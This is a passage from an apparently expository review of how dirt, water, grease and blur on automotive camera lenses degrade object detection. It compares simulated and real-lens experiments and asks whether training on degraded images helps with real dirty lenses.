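The index may also describe a smaller area than its name suggests. One example frame has a dirtiness of 0.35 per cent, or about 3,200 pixels, and a CCI of 0.22. That much mud would give the highest CCI if it formed a disc in the exact centre, and even then the CCI could reach 0.22 only if the Gaussian had a standard deviation of about 45 pixels or less. Half the weight would then lie within about 53 pixels of the centre, in a frame 1,280 pixels wide. Mud over a pedestrian stepping off the kerb at the side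 would hardly change the index.

### From missed objects to driving errors

A detection score counts every missed object equally, but missing a car in a side street may not affect the driving. Ceccarelli and Secci, whose list of camera failures appeared in the previous section, also fed images altered to mimic such failures to a self-driving agent in a simulator and measured driving errors and collisions instead of detection scores.

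The agent's mistakes in this setup affect the frames it sees next, unlike in a test on stored pictures. Software alters each frame from the simulated camera, the agent steers or brakes based on the altered frame, and the car's new position determines the next frame. An error can therefore grow, for example when a slight drift to the left hides the lane markings behind a dirty patch. The agent can also correct the error if the next few frames are good enough.

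Two faults that reduce recall equally can differ in danger, largely because of when the misses occur. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames a second and two faults each reduce recall for pedestrians to 0.5. The first causes misses at random, independently in each frame. The chance of missing the same pedestrian ten times in a row is then 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000, so the car loses very little time. The second is a patch of mud that completely hides half the pedestrians and doesn't affect the rest. A hidden pedestrian stays hidden for all ten frames, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 m.

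Collision counts have a weakness, since they depend on the traffic in the simulation. An agent that fails to notice a red light and drives through an empty junction doesn't hit anything. Counting driving errors as well as collisions helps because it includes such mistakes.

### What software can reproduce

The main advantage of digital tests is that they isolate the effect of blur or dirt. Csikor and Hollósi's 72,880 muddy frames contain the same objects as the clean ones. To do the same on a real road, a team would have to drive each route eleven times, with every pedestrian moving the same way each time. Software can also add blur or dirt in small steps, which is how the cell study found its threshold and the mud study found its unexpected dip. Other researchers can rerun the same test on later models.

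The main weakness of these experiments is that the altered images may not match what a real lens produces. Csikor and Hollósi say they do not know exactly how aiSim generates its mud. Real mud sits a few millimetres or centimetres from the aperture and casts a wide shadow with soft edges, so a simulator that draws crisp splashes on the picture tests a different fault.

Even plain defocus is hard to simulate, because a real lens blurs the light before it reaches the sensor, and the sensor then adds noise that is not blurred. Software that blurs a finished photograph smooths the noise along with the scene. A Gaussian blur of 2 pixels reduces independent pixel noise to about 14 per cent of its original level. Digitally blurred images therefore have less noise than images from a defocused lens, and the difference is most noticeable at night, when noise is strong.

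Bright lights cause a larger error. Suppose a distant headlamp fills one pixel and is 50 times as bright as the brightest value the camera can record. A real blur of 2 pixels spreads its light so that the central pixel gets 4 per cent of it. That is still twice the maximum, so the photograph shows a solid white blob. A sharp photograph records the headlamp at only the maximum value, so blurring that photograph digitally leaves a faint grey spot at 4 per cent of full brightness. The digital test therefore never exposes a detector to the white blob, which could hide a cyclist beside the car.

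Digital tests also can't measure how often a fault occurs. ImageNet-C gives equal weight to all 15 corruptions and all five strengths, although they don't occur equally often on real roads. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.90 through a clean lens and 0.50 through a muddy one. If the lens is muddy for 1 per cent of the driving time, average recall is 0.896. If it is muddy for 20 per cent, as it might be on a farm track in winter, average recall is 0.82. Simulation can provide both recall figures, but the share of time has to be measured on vehicles in use.

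## Tests with real water, dirt and grease on real lenses

When researchers put real water or dirt in front of a lens, light passes through it before reaching the sensor, so refraction, bright lamps and sensor noise affect the image as they would outdoors, even if nobody knows how to model them. These experiments are harder to repeat exactly because no two splashes match and drops move while the camera is recording. Most of this work uses water. There is little evidence on grease, and none of the studies below tested a detector behind real mud.

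### Drops on two kinds of glass

Kim and colleagues placed a flat cover glass in front of a camera and compared bare glass with glass that had a water-repelling coating. Drops stood up as beads on the coated glass and spread out on the bare glass. The contact angle, which is the angle inside the water between the glass and the edge of the drop, was 112.5 degrees on the coated glass and 66 degrees on the bare glass. Surfaces with a contact angle above 90 degrees are called hydrophobic, or water-repelling, and those with a smaller angle are called hydrophilic, or water-attracting.

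The researchers used a pipette to put a single drop of 1, 3, 5 or 10 microlitres in the centre of the glass (a microlitre is a cubic millimetre). The camera photographed a slanted edge 1 m away under even light. The loss of MTF50 rose from about 10 per cent with the smallest drop to 80 per cent with the largest. The loss averaged over 60 per cent on bare glass and was at most 20 per cent on coated glass.

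Much of this difference follows from the shape of the drops. If a drop is a slice of a sphere, which ignores sagging, its volume V depends on the contact angle θ and the radius r of the wet circle on the glass:

V = πr³ (2 + cos θ)(1 − cos θ)² / (3 sin³ θ)

On coated glass the drop bulges out beyond the wet circle, to a width of 2r / sin θ. The formula gives these widths:

| Volume | Width on coated glass | Width on bare glass |
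|---|---|---|
| 1 µL | 1.4 mm | 1.9 mm |
| 3 µL | 1.9 mm | 2.7 mm |
| 5 µL | 2.3 mm | 3.3 mm |
| 10 µL | 2.9 mm | 4.1 mm |

Kim and colleagues found that drops larger than 5 microlitres slid off upright coated glass, while bare glass held drops of up to 10 microlitres. The widest drop that stays in place is therefore about 2.3 mm across on coated glass and 4.1 mm on bare glass, a difference of about three times in area. If the lens aperture is 3 mm wide, the drop on coated glass bends part of the light for a pixel, while the larger drop on bare glass can bend all of it. The paper also gives results for a 10-microlitre drop on coated glass, although its own observation implies that a drop this size would slide off.

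To test many drops at once, the researchers sprayed the glass from 15 cm away. They measured how much of a 30 mm circle the water covered, and averaged five trials:

| Spray | Coated glass covered | Bare glass covered |
|---|---|---|
| Slight (0.1 mL) | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| Moderate (0.5 mL) | 36.8% | 45.9% |
| Severe (1.0 mL) | 44.1% | 54.9% |

Behind bare glass, MTF50 fell almost to zero at the moderate and severe levels, and at the severe level the boundary between black and white became unrecognisable. The covered areas on bare and coated glass differ by only about 10 percentage points, so area alone is unlikely to explain the difference in sharpness. A flat drop, as on bare glass, shifts much of the light by a small angle, which smears the edge. A steep bead, as on coated glass, scatters more of the light farther away, creating haze that barely affects MTF50. The sharpness figures may therefore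 understate the harm behind coated glass, where the team's pictures showed a change of colour across the whole image.

### Detectors behind the drops

For the detection tests, Kim and colleagues pointed the same camera at a large 4K screen 1 m away. They displayed each picture, filmed it through clean and wet glass, and compared the detector's results with hand-drawn boxes. Two halogen lamps beside the camera imitated headlamps and street lights.

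The single-drop test used 2,000 pictures, each showing five people the team had photographed outdoors at distances of 5 to 50 m. Through clean glass, the detector YOLOv8x scored an mAP of 0.989 for the largest people and 0.74 for the smallest. Its score fell more with larger drops and smaller people.

The published figures for the worst case differ somewhat, but they all indicate that the detector misses most small people behind one badly placed drop. The abstract gives a loss of up to 90 per cent for small objects, while the discussion gives a fall from 0.74 to 0.12 for the smallest people, which is 84 per cent. The results section reports that drops larger than 3 microlitres on bare glass cut mAP to zero. The discussion also describes the largest people as relatively unaffected, which is hard to reconcile with an mAP of zero unless the zero applies only to smaller people or to some of the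 conditions.

The drop was deliberately placed at the centre of the glass, so the 90 per cent figure is closer to a worst case than to the average effect of a raindrop. But the test was too easy in one respect, because the smallest people averaged 565 square pixels, over six times the area of the pedestrian in the first section, who was 5 pixels wide and 17 tall.

The spray tests used 600 pictures from driving and security cameras, with seven classes of object. The team ran four detectors built in different ways:

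- YOLOv8x and RTMDet find and classify objects in a single step.
- DetectoRS first proposes regions and then classifies them.
- DINO is a transformer.

All four detectors lost mAP at every level of spray, with the largest losses at the severe level and larger losses behind bare glass than behind coated glass. Kim and colleagues chart the losses for each detector but don't rank the four in the text. Because all four lost mAP, the problem is unlikely to come from one particular detector design. However, all four were trained on the same clean COCO photographs, so the test can't separate the effect of design from the effect of training.

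### What filming a screen leaves out

The screen lets researchers show the same scene through clean and wet glass, which is nearly impossible on a road. The camera has to focus closer than it would on a road, but for a drop 1 cm from the lens, focusing at 1 m instead of far away changes the drop's blur by only about 1 per cent.

Brightness is a bigger problem, because a screen can't show a headlamp or a low sun at anything like its true intensity, and these lights make a wet lens hardest to use. The halogen lamps partly make up for this, but they stayed still, while Kim and colleagues note that real headlamps keep changing in position and brightness. A drop also collects light from well outside the picture, which may be bright sky outdoors but in the laboratory is whatever lies beyond the edge of the screen.

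The pictures also pass through two cameras, the one that took them and the one that films the screen. The second camera has about half as many pixels across as the screen, so it can lose fine detail even through clean glass. This may partly explain why the score for the smallest people was only 0.74 before any water was added.

Two of the eight authors, Yoseph Yang and Daegeun Kim, worked for the company Microsystems. Kim was one of the two corresponding authors. The other corresponding author, Sangkug Chung of Myongji University, has co-written papers on lens covers that clear themselves with sound waves or heat. The paper concludes that effective cleaning is important, so its authors had an interest in finding large losses in recognition. That is a reason to look closely at choices such as the central drop, but only a weak reason to doubt the direction of the results, which we would expect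 from the optics anyway.

### Rain at driving speed

Kim and colleagues tested in still air, but a moving car drives into the rain, and wind pushes the drops across the glass. Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab reproduced these conditions in a small wind tunnel at Ontario Tech University in Canada for *Wind-Driven Rain Effects on Automotive Camera and LiDAR Performances* (2022). They released water from a height, and the wind broke it into drops and blew them at the sensors. A laser instrument measured their size and number.

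The team simulated light, moderate and heavy rain at 50, 75 and 100 km/h. The rain reaching the sensors ranged from 5.7 mm an hour (light rain at 50 km/h) to 194.4 mm an hour (heavy rain at 100 km/h). Heavy rain at 50 km/h, moderate rain at 75 km/h and light rain at 100 km/h all gave about 33 mm an hour, so comparing them shows the effect of speed when the amount of water is about the same.

The paper's factors for converting natural rain to rain on the sensor warrant some caution. They rise about sevenfold, from 1.4 at 50 km/h to 10 at 100 km/h. A car driving twice as fast sweeps through twice as much air each second, so simple geometry predicts only a doubling. Airflow around the car may explain part of the difference.

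The camera sat behind an uncoated acrylic cover with a contact angle of 62 degrees, close to that of Kim and colleagues' bare glass. Pao and colleagues scored its images by dividing each frame into 63 boxes and using a neural network to judge which were in focus. More boxes went out of focus as the rain got heavier or the speed increased. In heavy rain at 100 km/h, only small areas stayed sharp. Larger drops blurred their part of the picture more strongly, while dense small drops blurred more of the picture and lowered its contrast.

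The same test included a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. Heavier rain made its distance readings worse. With the same amount of water, however, higher speed improved the lidar's readings and worsened the camera's images. The lidar used a single beam 2 degrees wide, and the researchers suggest that a fast-moving drop left this beam sooner. The camera covered 140 degrees, so a drop that moved a little stayed in the picture.

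These results have two main limits. Pao and colleagues used a focus network that other researchers had developed for microscope images, and a car might still be detectable in a box that the network marks as blurred. The drops also hit the cover at only 25 to 32 km/h, because wind can't accelerate them to full driving speed over such a short distance. A drop hitting at 100 km/h has roughly ten times as much energy, so it could spread and splash differently.

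Later work made the rain more realistic. *An Investigation of ADAS Camera Performance Degradation Using a Realistic Rain Simulation* (Li, Pao and colleagues, 2024) describes a full-scale system in the university's climatic wind tunnel that matches the intensity of rain and its range of drop sizes at each driving speed. Ordinary spray nozzles tend to produce a mist of unnaturally fine drops. The paper is mainly about the test method, but it includes sample results for object detection.

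Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab also published a camera study in 2024 comparing water-repelling and water-attracting lens surfaces. According to Kim and colleagues, it measured detection with a single stop sign. A stop sign is large, red and designed to stand out, so that test can't show how often a system would miss a pedestrian in a dark coat. So far, this line of research has examined the physics of rain more thoroughly than how often systems miss objects.

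### Why lidar and cameras may need different covers

*Driving in the Rain* (Pao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found in wind tunnel tests that water-attracting covers worked better for lidar than water-repelling ones. Many drivers, by contrast, treat their windscreens with a water-repelling product.

*A Multivariable Model for Predicting Automotive LiDAR Visibility Under Driving-In-Rain Conditions* (2026) extends this to more than 35 cover materials, with contact angles from 5 to 150 degrees. The score is the number of laser points that return from a fixed target in rain, as a share of the number that return in dry conditions. The results fall into three groups:

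| Cover | What the water does | Lidar points that return |
|---|---|---|
| Water-attracting | Spreads into thin, fairly flat films | Moderate share, falling as rain gets heavier |
| Water-repelling | Leaves small rounded drops stuck to the cover | Low share in almost all conditions |
| Extremely water-repelling | Bounces or rolls off, leaving most of the cover dry | Highest share |

The extremely water-repelling cover scored best, followed by the water-attracting cover and then the ordinary water-repelling one. Tilting the cover or adding a flap to guide the air changed the scores only modestly.

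The paper fits the results with a formula:

visibility = a(λ) × exp(b(λ) × x) + c

Here x is the rain reaching the sensor in millimetres per hour and λ is the contact angle. The terms a and b describe the cover material. The term c accounts for different drop sizes and is zero for the rain in these tests. The behaviour changes at a contact angle of about 80 degrees, below the usual dividing line of 90, because wind and gravity also act on the drops. The researchers tested the formula on six covers they had not used to fit it, and the largest error was about 18 per cent.

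The slope of the water's surface explains why films do less harm than beads. If a camera or a laser points straight out through water whose surface slopes at an angle φ, refraction shifts its line of sight by

shift = arcsin(1.33 sin φ) − φ

A thin film of water with a slope of 10 degrees bends light by just over 3 degrees, and a slope of 40 degrees bends it by 19. At slopes beyond about 49 degrees, the water surface reflects all the light back into the drop. On the bare glass in the Korean tests, this would affect roughly the outer third of a drop's area, which fits the dark rim in earlier researchers' drop models.

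The choice of target may also favour water-attracting covers. The lidar pointed at a large screen 3.3 m away. A beam bent by 3 degrees lands about 17 cm off target on that screen, and its echo still counts as a returned point. At 50 m the same beam would land 2.6 m off target and could miss a pedestrian. The same bend would degrade a camera image, since it shifts light by more than 50 pixels with the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier. This may partly explain why the rankings for lidar and cameras differ. The paper also limits its formula to pulsed lidars like the one in the test.

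The main evidence for water-repelling camera covers is the comparison by Kim and colleagues, which tested only two surfaces. One was bare glass with a contact angle of 66 degrees, which is not strongly water-attracting. A surface with an angle of 5 or 10 degrees would spread the water into a much flatter film, which might suit a camera well.

Manufacturers have backed both approaches. Konica Minolta's *High-durability hydrophilic coating technology for lens surfaces* promotes a water-attracting coating to keep camera lenses clear in rain. Just Auto's *Hyundai Mobis gets grant for patent granted for a vehicle camera* describes a water-repelling layer with a contact angle of at least 100 degrees. The product page and the patent show what the companies think is worth selling or protecting, but neither tests one type of coating against the other.

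Coatings also wear out. Konica Minolta says that many conventional water-attracting coatings gradually lose this property, and that heat, humidity and abrasion are among the conditions they withstand poorly. Test results from a new cover may therefore not apply to the same cover after a few years of washing and sunlight.

The lidar research also involves commercial interests. The 2026 study used a patented rain system, and *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives*, by Pao, Howorth and colleagues, has three co-authors from the car-parts company Magna. The finding that ordinary water-repelling covers do badly doesn't obviously help the patent holder or Magna.

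### Raindrops on windscreens

An earlier study, *Effect of Adherent Rain on Vision-Based Object Detection Algorithms* (Hamzeh, El-Shair and Rawashdeh, 2020), tested detectors in natural rain. The researchers mounted a camera behind a windscreen and recorded at different rain intensities. They compared each wet frame with a clear one from just after the wiper had passed.

Both frames contain the same grey sky, wet road and falling rain, so any difference in detection should come mainly from the drops on the glass. Comparing a rainy day with a sunny one would mix the effect of the drops with the effects of the sky, road and falling rain. The two frames must be close in time, because a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m in a tenth of a second. A wiper can also leave a thin film of water, so even the "clear" frame may be slightly blurred.

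Hamzeh and colleagues compared the accuracy, precision and recall of three then-standard detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLO. They noted that most earlier work on raindrops had tried to remove them from pictures without measuring how much they harmed detection. Their camera was further from the drops than a camera with water on its own cover, so each drop affects a smaller part of the view but can hide that part more completely, as with mud on a windscreen.

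The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested whole cars by mounting a high-pressure water jet on the roof and aiming it at the windscreen in front of the camera, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. The cars hit a stationary dummy vehicle in 33 per cent of runs at 56 km/h. Lane keeping was ineffective in 69 per cent of runs at 72 km/h, and none of the cars warned that the water had impaired the system. A constant jet doesn't reproduce natural rain very well, but the test included the cars' real brakes and steering.

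### Fingerprints, dust and scratches

Choi, Park and Kim (2025) took 1,588 degraded photographs of 300 scenes for *SIDL*, the broadest collection of real pictures for these faults. They fixed an iPhone 12 Pro to a tripod and slid thin plastic films in front of its lens. For fingerprints, they pressed a finger with hand cream on it against the film. For dust, they sandwiched sand and tiny threads between two films. They sprayed water for drops and cut the film with a knife for scratches. They used new films for every scene so that a model couldn't memorise one pattern of dirt.

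Each kind of contaminant or damage had a recognisable effect on the images. Fingerprints usually blurred the whole image evenly, and more grease caused more blur. Dust darkened or hid parts of the scene and scattered light. Scratches scattered light in particular directions. Water refracted light strongly and sometimes produced circular shapes.

Choi and colleagues then tested six programs designed to restore the clean picture. They measured how closely each restored pixel matched the original, but did not test recognition. Among the most degraded pictures, fingerprints gave the worst result of any single contaminant for all six programs. Among the least degraded, fingerprints gave the best or second-best result for all six. The effect of a fingerprint can therefore range from slight to severe, so researchers who test one need to report how greasy it was.

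A detector may still work on an image with a poor pixel score. A haze that brightens the whole picture, for example, changes every pixel but may leave a car easy to recognise. Dodge and Karam's low-contrast result suggests that a thin, even smudge is a fairly mild fault in soft light. It doesn't show what happens when a greasy lens faces headlamps at night, and no study covered here tested a detector on images taken through a real fingerprint.

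As a first test, researchers could run a detector on the clean and smudged versions of each scene in the SIDL photographs and count the objects it finds only in the clean one. They would also need the pictures taken through clean film, because the film itself causes visible artefacts in strong light. Choi and colleagues put fingerprints and water directly on a phone lens and judged by eye that the pictures looked similar to those taken through film. However, hand cream may not scatter light exactly as skin grease does.

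Wang, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Image Artifacts From Scratched Lens Protectors*, collected photographs of real scenes taken through scratched protectors. They found a wide variety of artifact patterns, sometimes combined with flare. This work also focuses on repairing the images.

### Where real and digital tests agree or differ

Detectors lose small objects first in both kinds of test. In *Impact of Raindrops on Camera-Based Detection in Software-Defined Vehicles*, Luo, Xu and colleagues pasted four types of drop onto clean driving pictures. Under the most harmful type, a dense pattern of tiny drops, the detector found 25 per cent fewer cars, 81 per cent fewer traffic lights and 73 per cent fewer people in one lighting condition. In the other, it found 36, 94 and 97 per cent fewer. The paper's text and chart disagree about which condition was day and which was night. Traffic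 lights and people usually take up less of the picture than cars do, so this matches what Kim and colleagues found with real water.

The digital figures are less precise than they look. Luo and colleagues counted boxes and treated the detector's results on clean pictures as correct, so a false box could cancel out a missed object. In one condition, flat drops increased the number of reported traffic lights by 32 per cent.

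Digital tests can get the optics of tiny drops wrong. Suppose drops 0.5 mm wide cover a fifth of the glass, 1 cm in front of a lens with a 3 mm aperture. Each drop intercepts less than 3 per cent of the light for any pixel. If the drops are evenly spread, every pixel loses about a fifth of its direct light, and a weaker image of the scene remains under a haze. Software that pastes the same drops onto a finished picture completely alters a fifth of the pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. It could easily hide a distant traffic light that would still be visible through the real glass. The pasted version would be more accurate for drops on a windscreen further from the lens.

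Real drops can also make a detector report objects that aren't there, which can cause a vehicle to brake for no reason. In a photograph from a real rainy drive, Luo and colleagues' detector labelled distortions from raindrops as cars. A drop can bend light from a real headlamp so that the headlamp appears in an empty part of the road. Simulated mud that only darkens the picture tests mainly for missed objects, so it is less suited to finding these false detections.

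Lamps widen the gap further. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, light from the halogen lamps turned parts of the wet image yellow. Dai, Li and colleagues note in *Flare7K* that flare from artificial lights at night degrades the performance of vision algorithms. The same dirty lens can therefore give a usable picture on an empty road and a poor one when a car approaches with its headlights on.

Finally, real water can run off a lens as more of it lands, whereas each step up in strength in a corruption benchmark is meant to make the image worse. Kim and colleagues found that drops merged as they sprayed more water, which made the view worse at first. Above 1.25 mL, the merged drops generally slid down the glass and took others with them. Light rain can therefore leave a lens wetter than heavy rain does, and drops too small to slide can stay on the glass after the rain stops.

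## Does training on degraded images prepare a model for a real dirty lens?

Most of the models in these tests were trained on clean images, so part of their failure may come from their training rather than from the lens. The obvious remedy is to add blurred or dirty images to the training data, and this works very well against the faults that engineers simulate in those images. There is much less evidence about real dirt, because researchers have mostly tested models trained this way on digitally simulated faults.

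### Training on blurred pictures

*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, January 2026) shows how much training on degraded images can help. The study, from the German Aerospace Center, uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck, each only 32 pixels square. The team trained a ResNet-18 network on 45,000 of the pictures and varied the share that were blurred from 0 to 100 per cent, with ten training runs at each setting.

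Under the strongest blur, a Gaussian of 2 pixels, a network trained without blurred pictures classified about 20 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When 10 to 20 per cent of the training pictures had the same blur, accuracy rose above 80 per cent. With blurs of 0.5 and 1 pixel, it reached about 90 per cent.

On such a small picture, 2 pixels is 6 per cent of the width, equivalent to a blur of 120 pixels in a frame 1,920 pixels wide. By the formula for Gaussian blur, a pattern keeps at least half its contrast only if its repeats are at least about 11 pixels apart, and only three such repeats fit across the picture. A network evidently needs very little detail to tell a ship from a frog when the object fills the frame. The study did not test finding a distant pedestrian, which is a different task.

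The paper is unclear about how much training on blurred pictures reduces accuracy on clean ones. The abstract calls the loss minimal, but the results section says that networks trained with the two stronger blurs "drop around 20%" on clean pictures as the blurred share of the training set rises. That could mean a loss of 20 percentage points or a fall to 20 per cent, and the paper doesn't say at what share it happens. It does say that a 10 per cent share doesn't compromise clean accuracy, so the large drop probably comes when nearly all the training pictures are blurred.

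An older and more detailed experiment supports that reading. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, took VGG-16, a network already trained on sharp ImageNet pictures, and trained it for three more passes through the data with blurred pictures mixed in. They imitated defocus with flat discs of 2 to 8 pixels in radius, on pictures whose shorter side was 384 pixels. The scores are top-5 accuracy, the percentage of pictures for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses:

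| Test pictures | Original network | Sharp and defocused training | Only the strongest defocus | Sharp and camera-shake training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Straight horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.7 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Training on a mix of sharp and blurred pictures recovered most of the accuracy lost under strong defocus and lowered accuracy on sharp pictures by only 0.3 points. Training only on strongly defocused pictures made the network perform very badly on sharp ones. Vasiljevic and colleagues conclude that the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on blur, since the blurred pictures still held enough information to identify the object.

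They also found that, after the extra training, the network's early layers still responded differently to a sharp picture and its blurred copy, but the responses had become similar by the last of its five pooling stages. Dodge and Karam, by contrast, had found that small changes in VGG-16's first layer grew into large ones by the last convolutional layer. The retrained network had apparently learned to discount the blur late in its processing, once each unit could draw on a large enough part of the picture.

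The gain was smaller when the task depended on position. In semantic segmentation, software labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, and researchers score the overlap between its regions and the true ones. Strong defocus cut this score from 70.0 to 23.1. Training on blurred pictures raised it only to 43.0, recovering 42 per cent of the loss, compared with 87 per cent in classification. The training also lowered the score on sharp pictures from 70.0 to 68.2. A detector has to locate objects as well as name them, so the segmentation result is probably the better guide to how much this training would help a car.

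### Whether the gain carries over to other faults

Training on one kind of blur may not help even with another kind of blur. In the table, training on defocus helped the network with camera shake, which moves the picture along an irregular path, but made it slightly worse at straight motion blur. Defocus removes fine detail in all directions, whereas straight motion removes it in only one.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) found much worse failures, and compared networks with people. Observers in a laboratory saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Across 82,880 trials covering 12 distortions, people did about as well as three standard networks when only the colours changed and better on everything else, with one of their larger leads under blur.

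Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on the distorted pictures. Each network beat the human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. People see little difference between the two. Training on eight kinds of picture at once didn't solve the problem. When the researchers left out one of the two noises, accuracy on it was 11 to 14 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent by chance and over 70 per cent for a network trained on that noise.

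*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers part of an explanation. The team trained networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured their accuracy under each corruption, averaged over five strengths. AutoAugment in the table is a mixture of ordinary image edits chosen by a search program, but the team removed the brightness and contrast edits. For the last column, they trained a separate network for each row on all the other corruptions in the benchmark that they could apply to training images.

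| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Trained with Gaussian noise | AutoAugment | Trained on the other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 97 | 95 |
| Black and white pixel noise | 54 | 83 | 86 | 90 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 88 | 94 |
| Defocus | 85 | 84 | 92 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 95 | 91 |
| Low contrast | 82 | 57 | 95 | 90 |

Training on noisy images made the network better at recognizing noisy images but much worse with fog and low contrast. Natural images consist mostly of coarse patterns, so random noise obscures their fine detail first. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse patterns, which fog and low contrast alter. Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise of one coarseness at a time. Under the coarsest noise, the noise-trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one.

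This matters for greasy lenses because the haze from a smudge is more like the fog and contrast changes in the tests than the noise. A team that adds noise to its training pictures to make its model more robust could be making it less accurate when there is a fingerprint on the lens. This is only a prediction, since Yin and colleagues didn't photograph anything through a smudge, but it would be easy to check.

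Training on noise that matches a fault's coarseness is not enough either. The same team made random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as the digital fog, and trained a network on it. Accuracy in the strongest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily but not coarse patterns, because those make up most of the picture.

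The last column seems to contradict Geirhos and colleagues, since these networks did well on corruptions that were not in their training data. One likely reason is that the training data included corruptions similar to most of them. The network tested on defocus was trained on Gaussian blur, and the one tested on black and white pixels was trained on other types of noise at the same strength. Geirhos and colleagues included only one other type of noise, and their uniform noise came with a loss of colour and contrast.

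### How similar the training has to be

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested the idea of close relatives directly. They needed a number for how alike two image changes are. A network trained on clean pictures turns each picture x into a list of numbers F(x), taken from its last hidden layer. The effect of an image change t is the average shift that it causes in this list:

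f(t) = average over pictures of [F(t(x)) − F(x)]

The distance from a training scheme to a corruption is then the smallest gap between any sampled augmentation a and the average effect of the corruption c:

distance = smallest over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

They take the smallest gap rather than the average because a network can learn a lot from rare examples. In one experiment, they mixed two kinds of change into the training pictures and gradually reduced the share that matched the test pictures. The error stayed low until that share was almost zero.

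The team then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in the CIFAR version of ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Some of the similarities were easy to overlook, such as the one between motion blur and an edit that overlays several copies of a picture, each shifted sideways. Networks trained with this edit improved on motion blur without being trained on it. A developer can therefore leave the test corruption out of the training set, as good practice requires, and still train on a near copy of it.

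To measure how much this flatters the usual benchmark, Mintun and colleagues built a second one from ten corruptions as unlike ImageNet-C as possible but equally hard for an ordinary network. They fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation scored. The figures are error rates in per cent, so lower is better:

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Checkerboard only |
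|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | 49.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 43.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 46.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 48.5 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 49.8 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to pictures in square patches, improved on ordinary training by 8.8 points on one benchmark but only 1.1 on another, so nearly all of its gain depended on the choice of benchmark. DeepAugment passes each picture through another network whose inner workings are randomly disturbed, and AugMix overlays several randomly edited copies of a picture. Used together, they kept 9.4 points of their 17.1-point gain.

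The checkerboard column is the most relevant to mud, because that corruption hides parts of the picture. The best scheme overall didn't help there, while AutoAugment, one of the weaker schemes on ImageNet-C, did best. Mintun and colleagues suggest this is because some of AutoAugment's edits shift the picture and leave blank areas, so its networks had already trained on images with missing regions. To the extent that a digital checkerboard resembles mud, a buyer who ranked these networks by their ImageNet-C scores would have chosen badly for a muddy camera.

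### Real photographs

All the results so far come from digital corruptions, and researchers disagree about how well such results apply to real photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, are the main sceptics. According to their critics, they hold that robustness to synthetic corruptions is largely unrelated to real-world robustness, and that augmentation does little to improve real-world robustness.

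For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) searched Flickr for object names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Larger networks, more training data, extra attention layers and varied augmentation, which had all helped on the synthetic benchmark ImageNet-C, also helped on these photographs. DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the agreement between the two sets of results as strong validation of synthetic benchmarks.

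Much of the disagreement comes from testing on different real photographs. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the sceptics relied on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet test set. Nobody chose those photographs for blur, so training on blurred images does little to help a network recognise them. Mintun and colleagues suggest that results on synthetic faults carry over to real faults only when the two are similar. On that view, both sides can be right, and whether the training helps with a dirty lens has to be tested separately.

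The Flickr photographs are also less degraded than images from a bad lens, because someone thought each one worth uploading and could still name the object in it. A camera on a car records without this selection and may keep recording when nothing in the image is recognisable.

Two later benchmarks come closer to real optics, though both cover only clean lenses. OpticsBench (2023) replaces the round blur of ImageNet-C with the lopsided blur that lens aberrations such as coma and astigmatism produce, and accuracy differed strongly between the two kinds of blur. ImageNet-ES (2024) consists of photos of a display, taken under varied room lighting and camera settings. Training with such variations improved results on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C.

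There are four separate reasons to expect that training on computed degradations will fall short on a lens with dirt on it.

### Blur covers the whole picture and mud covers part of it

Vasiljevic and colleagues deliberately applied the same blur across the whole picture, as did the January 2026 study. A network can adapt to this by relying less on fine detail everywhere. Mud on a lens hides one region of the picture, leaves a soft border around it, and may leave the rest perfectly sharp. The same adaptation would then discard good information from the clean part.

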